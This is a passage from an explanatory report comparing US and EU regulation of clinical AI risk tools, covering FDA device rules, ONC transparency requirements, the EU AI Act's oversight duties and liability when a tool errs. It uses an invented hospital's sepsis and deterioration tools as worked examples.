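The FDA's examples give some idea of which software it regulates. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event within 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. The FDA would also not apply device rules to a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if doctors use it for planning. A tool that predicts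 deterioration within the next week falls between these examples, so its supplier would have to guess whether the rules apply or ask the FDA.

Critics who call NarxCare's overdose score a medical device have relied on a statement about risk scores in the 2022 guidance, which the 2026 version omits. They may now do better to argue that prescribers cannot review the basis of the score because they cannot see how much each input adds to it.

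### A sepsis score under both versions

Ward Sepsis Alert, the invented Northfield tool, estimates each patient's risk every hour and alerts staff when the risk reaches 12%. It would be a device under both versions. Under the 2022 version, it would have failed the third criterion because it gives a risk score for a specific disease and because it issues an urgent alert. It would also have failed the fourth, because staff responding to possible sepsis have too little time to review the basis of the alert. In the 2026 version, the FDA gives a nearly identical case as an example of software that is still a device: it analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alerts a clinician.

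The tool might also fail the first criterion, because the FDA treats hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern. The agency now adds that vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters generally are not a pattern.

Making the model readable would not change the result. If Northfield replaced it with a five-item point score that any nurse could add up in her head, software that used the score to set off a sepsis alarm would still be a device. The FDA's concern is the lack of time, and a simpler model would not give the nurse more time.

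Suppose the supplier sells a different version for routine clinic visits. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis over the next year, so that a doctor can consider vaccinations, and it never sends an alert. In 2022 the FDA considered this kind of software a device because it produced a risk score. In 2026 the FDA would probably not regulate it if the inputs were well established and the doctor could review the basis of the estimate.

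The FDA may not have reviewed a tool even if the tool is a device in principle. The supplier first decides whether its product is exempt, and the FDA may never check that decision unless somebody complains. A hospital buying a sepsis tool should therefore ask for the FDA authorisation or, if there is none, the supplier's written reasons for thinking the tool does not need one.

### What record suppliers have had to disclose

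Another federal body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets the rules for certified health-record software. Hospitals have a strong reason to buy certified software, because they need it to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. ONC used this incentive in a 2024 rule, HTI-1, to make predictive tools more transparent. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that from January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to give users access to 31 facts about it, called source attributes.

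The source attributes covered who built the tool and who paid for it, what it predicted, its intended use, and the uses its developer advised against. They also covered the training data, the process for making the tool fair, external validation, measured performance, and plans for maintenance and updates. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to have access to a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Suppliers also had to analyse each tool's risks, including those to fairness and safety, and publish a summary of how they managed them.

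This was close to the one-page label that supporters of testing want, and it would have shown a hospital that the cost tool predicted spending. The rule also covered many of the tools in use, because most hospitals with predictive models get some of them from the company that supplies their health record software.

The rule required disclosure but set no minimum standard of performance, so a supplier could truthfully report that no external validation results were available and still have its software certified. The supplier's full duties covered the tools it supplied itself, not every model that a hospital connected to the record. According to ONC (2024), a hospital could also let only selected users open the source attributes, so a nurse answering an alert might not have been able to see them.

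### Why ONC is removing the requirement

ONC published the HTI-5 final rule on 28 October 2026. When it takes effect on 28 December, suppliers will no longer have to provide any source attributes or carry out the risk management that HTI-1 required. Until then, both requirements remain in the regulations.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce burdens on developers, give them more time for their customers' needs and increase competition. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's reasons for dropping the source attributes were that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The health department expects the whole of HTI-5, which also removes many requirements unrelated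 to AI, to save $1.55 billion.

Most commenters opposed this change. Some argued that ONC had focused on the wrong readers, because the information was mainly for the hospital teams that choose tools and check their safety. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The California Attorney General (2026) objected that transparency is the basis of accountability. But RSNA, the radiologists' society, broadly supported the wider rule's aim of cutting costs and regulatory burdens.

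Hospitals and other commenters also warned that HTI-5 would shift work from suppliers to customers, who would have to check products themselves and negotiate for features that certification used to guarantee. ONC replied that customers were probably already paying for those features and might now see what each one costs. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) points out that ONC assumed in its economic analysis that suppliers would invest their savings in new products rather than lower their prices.

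ONC is probably right about bedside use, since the Dutch clinicians Mingels interviewed expected much the same. But a low number of views by clinicians is weak evidence of how useful the information was to a purchasing committee, which might read it once before buying a tool for 500 beds. How often committees used the source attributes to reject or restrict a tool would be better evidence.

Leaving safety to the FDA also creates a gap, because the FDA does not review exempt tools. The exemption assumes that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, which requires much of the same information, so a supplier that claims it still has a reason to describe its data and validation. However, the FDA only recommends what details to include, and nobody checks them before sale. A hospital that wants all 31 facts after 28 December should write them into its contract and require an update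 with each new version.

### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts and simple formulas as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

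Most clinical scores use age, so the duty covers most risk tools. But checking inputs is a poor way to find some of the worst problems. A hospital that checked only whether race was an input would have approved both the cost tool and an early warning score that relied on a faulty oximeter reading. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such tools.

The rule places these duties on the hospital and gives it no right to information from the supplier. HTI-1's source attributes partly filled this gap by including whether a tool used race, sex, age and other demographic data. From 28 December, a hospital using a model whose details are secret will have to get this information from the supplier some other way.

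The duty appears to have survived so far, though federal enforcement may be weaker than its wording suggests. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but left the part on decision support alone. A year later, ONC relied on the nondiscrimination rule as one reason for removing the source attributes. But a Federal Register contents list reproduced by vLex (2026) shows that in July 2026 the health department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the older law against race discrimination, to conform to an executive order. The order opposes liability for practices that harm a group unintentionally. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the department may now be less willing to act against a hospital whose tool is unintentionally biased, as the cost tool was.

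### What the EU requires of data and instructions

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A clinical tool can be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, as most software that informs diagnosis or treatment does. It can also be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as triage of emergency patients. The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer".

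Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant to the tool's purpose, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must suit the patients hospitals will use the tool on and take account of the setting. Suppliers must examine the data for bias and gaps, and consider what the data are supposed to measure. For example, a supplier that trained a tool on cost would have to examine its assumption that cost reflects illness.

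Article 10 does not require a supplier to publish its data or make its tool equally accurate for every group. It also does not require tests at each hospital that buys the tool. Data that represent patients across Europe reasonably well could satisfy the article and still be a poor match for the patients at one hospital in Lisbon.

Under Article 13, a high-risk tool must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The supplier must provide clear instructions that include the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must also cover performance for particular groups and information about the training data, but only "when appropriate", which a supplier could use to justify leaving out the group results that an auditor most wants to see. The instructions go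 to the hospital, and Article 13 doesn't require the supplier to show any of them to the nurse who receives an alert.

The Act does not require every high-risk model to have an explanation method. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", a tool's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what people may use to understand an output. A supplier could therefore sell an opaque model without SHAP charts or saliency maps, provided that hospital staff can interpret the results correctly by other means. For a sepsis tool, a calibration table and a list of known failures might help staff do this better than a chart would. A score from 0 to 100 with no information about how often patients with each score develop sepsis would be much harder to defend.

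### What people overseeing a tool must be able to do

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk tools so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It lists five things that the people assigned to oversee a tool must be able to do. The table takes these from *Article 14* in the European Commission's online text of the amended Act and applies them to Northfield's sepsis tool.

| Article 14(4) | What the people overseeing the tool must be able to do | Example for the sepsis tool | What the item does not demand |
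|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand its relevant capacities and limits, and watch for faults | They know that it misses more patients who take steroids | Knowing how the model calculates a score |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes alerts that turn out to be wrong | Proof that staff resist wrong outputs |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | They know that patients given a 40% risk on arrival developed sepsis only 25% of the time | A particular explanation method |
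| (d) | Decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A doctor examines the patient and dismisses the alert | A second opinion or a written reason |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the tool safely | A named manager turns off the alerts and the wards return to manual checks | A stop button for every nurse |

All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a tool that suggests vaccinations needs less oversight than one that recommends insulin doses. The supplier can build the necessary measures into the software or specify them for the hospital to carry out. The Act's requirement that two people separately confirm a result applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, not to medical tools.

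Item (b) is the hardest to put into practice. People who know about automation bias can still accept a wrong output, as the AI-trained physicians in Lahore did. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it is difficult to set clear standards for effective oversight, or for how well overseers must understand a system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for concentrating on suppliers and giving too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital could use software with excellent warnings and still leave one nurse to deal with 40 alerts in a shift.

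### What hospitals owe their staff and patients

Article 26 deals with part of this problem by placing duties on the hospital. The hospital must use the tool according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must also monitor the tool, keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think using the tool as instructed may be dangerous, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

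These duties cover most of what meaningful oversight needs. The exception is time, which Article 26 does not mention, although a hospital could hardly claim to support staff without giving them time to check outputs. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide, notes that the final Act is more specific about oversight than the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Act still does not set a number of training hours, a maximum number of alerts per nurse or a method for checking whether staff catch errors.

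If a hospital uses a tool to make or support decisions about people, and that use is one of those listed, it must also tell those people that it is using the tool. Under Article 86, a patient can ask for an explanation of a decision based on such a tool's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the patient believes it harmed their health, safety or rights. The hospital must explain the tool's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

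Suppose a triage tool rates a woman with chest pain as low priority, and she waits five hours. Under Article 86, she could ask how the rating affected the order in which staff saw patients and why they made her wait, but she couldn't demand the model's weights or a breakdown of how each input contributed to her score. A patient on a ward where a sepsis alert failed would have no right under Article 86 if the tool counted as high-risk only because it was a medical device, since the article covers only the uses listed in the Act. Other laws, including data protection law and national rules on patients' rights, may still help him.

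### When the EU duties begin

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force in late July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A triage tool may also be a medical device, in which case its supplier would be sensible to prepare for the December 2027 date.

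The new requirements generally do not apply to a tool already on the market by the relevant date until its design changes significantly, although the Act sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Two hospitals could therefore use similar sepsis tools in 2029 under different rules. European device law already requires suppliers to provide clinical evidence and instructions for use.

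### How the two systems compare

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What a clinician is told | For exempt tools, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, method, data and validation. Suppliers' duty to provide source attributes ends on 28 December 2026. | The supplier must give the hospital instructions, and the hospital must assign trained people to oversee the tool. |
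| What a clinician can do | The exemption assumes that she can review the advice and decide for herself. No general federal rule requires a device to let her override or stop it. | The people assigned to oversight must be able to disregard, override and stop the tool. |
| Who checks | The FDA reviews many devices before sale, but not exempt tools. The health department can investigate discrimination. | An outside body assesses most medical tools before sale. National authorities can investigate afterwards. |

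US regulators treat a clinician's ability to check a tool as a reason not to regulate it, while the EU makes it one of the requirements for regulated tools. The European approach suits urgent alerts better, because staff need to be able to overrule a sepsis tool and switch it off even if an outside body has assessed it. The American approach gives suppliers of less urgent tools a commercial reason to disclose how the tools work, since disclosure can spare suppliers a costly review.

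Some of the rules compared here do not yet apply. As of December 2026, an American hospital can still consult the source attributes for a few more weeks, and a European hospital will have no right to the information in Article 13 for at least another year.

Neither system would require Northfield to test a bought sepsis tool on its own past patients before switching it on. Article 26 comes closest, because it requires the hospital to monitor the tool and check the input data under the hospital's control. But monitoring starts once the tool is in use and largely follows the supplier's instructions. Local testing before launch, audits by patient group and random checks of accepted outputs are still mostly the hospital's choice under both systems.

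## Who is held responsible when a tool is wrong

Most of the rules in the last section apply before anyone is hurt. A patient harmed by a tool's error may want compensation, a judgement on whether the staff behaved properly, or an account of what happened. Each involves a different kind of responsibility.

Legal liability is the obligation to pay compensation. A court may set the compensation, but more often the parties settle privately. Professional accountability means a doctor answers to her employer and licensing board for how she practised, and they can discipline her even if nobody was hurt. The duty to explain falls mainly on the hospital and does not depend on fault. In England, for example, the law requires care providers to tell patients when something has gone seriously wrong and to apologise.

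A hospital can meet one of these obligations but not another, for instance by paying a settlement without finding out why the tool failed. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where law exists but nobody has clearly settled who must do what. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of studies of hospital AI, found that the responsibilities of clinicians, hospitals and vendors were poorly specified.

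### One missed deterioration

Suppose a 64-year-old woman is on a ward at Northfield, the invented hospital, with a kidney infection. At 8 pm a deterioration tool puts her risk at 10%. The ward's threshold for calling a senior doctor is 15%, so nobody calls one. A nurse tells the junior doctor that the patient seems confused, but her vital signs are only slightly abnormal. The doctor sees the 10% and asks for the next check at midnight. By then the woman is in septic shock. She survives, but with permanent kidney damage.

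A patient belongs to a group that supplied 1% of the training data. An audit later finds that 19% of patients in this group deteriorate when the tool predicts a 10% risk. She could bring three claims.

| Claim against | What she might argue | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A careful doctor would have examined a newly confused patient | The signs were mild, and nobody had told her the tool was unreliable for this group |
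| Hospital | It answers for its employees, and it never tested the tool on this group | It had too few such patients to detect the error |
| Developer | The tool was defective, or its instructions gave no warning | The tool was accurate overall, and the instructions told staff to use their own judgement |

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a causal link to the injury. The link can be hard to prove even when the breach is clear. Suppose a patient suffers lasting kidney damage after her treatment starts at midnight instead of 10 pm. Of 100 similar patients, 40 would suffer such damage if treated at midnight and 25 if treated at 10 pm, so earlier treatment would have spared 15 of the 40, or 38%. A court that asks whether earlier treatment would more likely than not have saved her kidneys would therefore reject the claim, although some American states compensate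 patients for a lost chance.

She also has to show that a better estimate would have changed her care. Here it would have, because 19% is above the ward's threshold. If the true risk had been 14%, the tool would still have been wrong, but a correct score would not have brought a senior doctor to her bed.

### The standard of care

A doctor is not negligent merely because she relied on a wrong output. American courts have traditionally compared her conduct with what other doctors customarily do, and some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. Juries usually decide after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

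Under the customary standard, a doctor who gives the usual treatment is fairly safe from liability, even if she rejects better advice from a tool. Legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* therefore conclude that the safest way for doctors to use medical AI is to confirm what they already planned. The scholars see this as a waste, because a tool that outperforms doctors will sometimes disagree with them.

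Opacity makes both following and overriding a tool harder to defend. If the Northfield doctor followed the score, she can show that the tool had done well in tests, which may not have included patients like this one, but not that the reasoning behind the score was sound. If she had overridden it because of the confusion, she could not have shown whether the score already accounted for that. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, adds that opacity makes it hard to establish what caused an error, and so whether the fault lies with the doctor who relied on the system or the developer who tested it.

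In either case, she can defend her decision better if she wrote a note at the time. For example, "Score 10%, but newly confused and tool untested in this group; examine now, repeat observations hourly" records a reason that another doctor can assess without examining the model.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who accept or reject advice

Court decisions on medical AI are scarce, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other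 dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Higher ratings mean a lower risk of liability. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

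| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The published text gives the German physicians' third rating as 60.07, an evident misprint for 6.07.)

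In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the other dose, so standard care did not fully protect her, although the legal theory had predicted it would. A doctor who gave the unusual dose scored 5.09 with the AI's support and 3.87 without it. Participants seem to have treated the AI's advice rather like a second opinion from a colleague.

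The effect of AI advice was smaller in the later American sample, where the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was 0.71 points, down from 1.90. Attitudes may have changed, but the two studies also worded the question slightly differently, and Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

German physicians were more lenient overall and rated acceptance of either dose about equally. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups judged accepting unusual advice as equivalent to rejecting it. This is less certain for the physicians, because their results are consistent with a difference of up to 0.67 points in favour of accepting it, which is almost as large as the 0.72-point penalty for rejecting standard advice. If court-appointed experts think as these physicians did, German doctors may have a legal reason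 to follow AI advice even when it is unusual.

Both studies used a single cancer case, with no opposing experts or jury deliberation. They also measured only how people judge a doctor after harm has occurred. A doctor who is confident that a recommended dose is dangerous lowers her chance of being sued by rejecting it, because the patient is then less likely to be harmed.

### Radiologists who disagree with the software

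Later experiments tested whether people would hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 members of the public and two invented lawsuits, one over a brain bleed and one over a chest abnormality. In the brain-bleed case, participants sided with the patient at these rates.

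| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants saw how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, so a radiologist who contradicts it looks careless. Learning about the AI's errors made participants more sympathetic to the radiologist. A hospital that measures its tools' error rates therefore also has evidence it can use to defend its staff, if the court admits it.

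Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study, published in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. The figure fell to 53%, still a majority, if he had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Reading first may therefore offer some legal protection as well as guarding against anchoring, but it takes extra time.

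Grayson Baird, a co-author, warns that radiologists may stop disagreeing with AI because it will count against them if they disagree and are wrong. Patients would then undergo unnecessary scans and treatment.

The Northfield doctor's case is most like the one where the AI also missed the bleed. In that case, the AI's miss lowered the share who sided with the patient only from 56% to 50%, so the reassuring score might help the doctor only a little.

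### How the public judges the hospital

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, npj Digital Public Health, 2026) reports two experiments, with 299 and 602 participants. The first compared reactions to harm involving AI, a human doctor or both. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that when AI was involved, people held the hospital more responsible and were more likely to take legal action than when only a doctor was involved.

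The second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In the first arrangement, the AI did the main task with limited oversight. In the second, it produced an output for the doctor to review. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and incorporated the AI's advice. Only the third arrangement significantly reduced blame of the hospital and the likelihood of complaints.

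Most alerts resemble the second arrangement, so a hospital should not expect "a doctor reviewed it" to satisfy an injured patient. Because of this finding, a hospital might also be tempted to advertise close collaboration while giving doctors two minutes per case, which could shift some of the blame from the hospital to the doctors.

### Claims against developers in Europe

European law will soon make it easier to claim against a developer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers software that developers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

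A patient would struggle to prove a defect in an opaque model without help. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The Northfield patient could start with the hospital's audit, if the hospital had kept the records needed for one, and then ask for details of the make-up of the training data.

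If the developer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the tool was defective. According to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*, the court also presumes this if the patient shows that the tool broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's rule on representative data could be one of these rules, but it does not apply yet. An obvious malfunction also creates the presumption, but a score of 10% that should have been 19% would probably not look like an obvious malfunction.

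A provision for technically complex products may help her most. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, and she shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court can presume it. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that earlier treatment would not have saved her kidneys.

Developers also cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if it came from an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Patients generally have three years to claim after they learn of the problem, with a ten-year limit for most injuries, which helps people harmed by a bias that nobody discovers for years.

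A tool already in use generally stays under the old liability rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says that a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new ones. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, which could include a hospital, can take on a manufacturer's liability. A hospital that wants to retrain a model to make it fairer to a neglected group should therefore get the developer's agreement first.

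National laws may not all be ready in time. Jones Day found in June 2026 that only Hungary had adopted its legislation, and Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. The directive also leaves claims against doctors and hospitals to other laws. A separate proposal would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In Britain, the Law Commission began consulting in October 2026 on whether to treat software as a product.

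### Claims and contracts in the United States

American patients can sue a developer for a defective design or an inadequate warning, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. Patients often must also show that a safer design was feasible. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools* (2024), Mello and Guha found that people injured by software had struggled to show this. The Northfield patient has an unusually good argument, since a simple recalibration for her group would have raised the score to 19%.

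A developer can argue that its duty was to warn the doctor, who then decided what to do. This argument is strongest for exempt decision support, because the doctor is supposed to be able to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA approval through the agency's most demanding route can block many state-law claims, but most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding route that usually doesn't block them.

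The contract between the hospital and the developer often determines who ultimately pays. It may disclaim any promise that the tool is accurate, cap the developer's liability, or require the hospital to cover the developer's losses. Suppose the hospital settles with a patient for $2 million, and the contract limits what it can recover from the developer to one year's fees of $250,000. The hospital or its insurer then bears the other $1.75 million, even if the training data alone caused the error.

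Such clauses do not bind the patient, who never signed the contract, and the European directive bars developers from using them to limit their liability to patients. Trade secrecy is a bigger obstacle for American patients. A judge can order a developer to hand over its validation data under a confidentiality agreement, but the patient first needs a lawyer who will take the case and an expert who can read the data. If the claim settles confidentially, other hospitals may never learn about the fault.

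### Elish's argument about blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them in an emergency. But much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

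The Northfield doctor was in a similar position. She did not choose the training data, the threshold or the number of patients she had to cover, but her name is on the decision to wait until midnight. Physicians interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* expected to remain responsible even though they do not control how the systems work. One thought it would be better if developers shared responsibility, but considered this unlikely in practice.

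Surveys suggest doctors disagree about who should be responsible. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of respondents held the clinician solely responsible for harm involving AI, most of the rest divided responsibility between two parties, and none blamed the developer alone. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

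### Why clinicians may need to keep final responsibility

Many patients want a doctor to remain responsible. Patients in the prostate cancer study wanted an identifiable physician behind every decision. One patient quoted in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* said, "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool."

There is also a practical argument for holding the doctor responsible. She can notice a patient's confusion that nobody has entered in the record, and she may look less carefully if someone else will answer for the result. The tool may also go unchecked if the doctor, hospital and developer each assume that another has checked it.

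This argument supports holding the Northfield doctor responsible for not examining a confused patient, since she knew about the confusion and could have walked to the bed, but not for a calibration error in the tool that only an audit of many patients could reveal. Elish's objection applies mainly when a hospital or developer uses the doctor's final decision as a reason not to examine its own decisions.

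### Proposals for sharing liability

Under enterprise liability, the patient would claim against the hospital alone, so she would not have to work out whose mistake mattered most. The hospital could then recover money from the developer. It would also have a financial reason to test tools by patient group, negotiate better contracts and give staff time to check outputs. *Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World* (2026), a narrative review, reports that emerging liability models favour shared enterprise responsibility of this kind.

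But a hospital that pays for every error may try to control its doctors more tightly, perhaps by disciplining anyone who departs from a tool's advice, as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit say an insurer did. Small hospitals would also be paying for faults they have little ability to find, so they would need insurance, or contracts that make developers pay for errors in training data.

*Diffused responsibility*, a 2022 paper on decision support, suggests risk pooling, in which the parties share the cost according to the degree of risk. A pooled fund could pay the Northfield patient without waiting for experts to agree on how much of her injury came from the data and how much from the delay at the bedside. The paper also proposes an information and feedback service for patients and clinicians, with room for reconciliation and acknowledging harm as well as legal claims.

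New Zealand already compensates people for many treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault. A fund for AI errors would have to charge developers more if their tools had caused more harm. If it charged them all the same, a developer that had neglected part of the population would pay no more than a careful one. The fund would also have to publish the findings of its investigations so that other hospitals could check their own patients.
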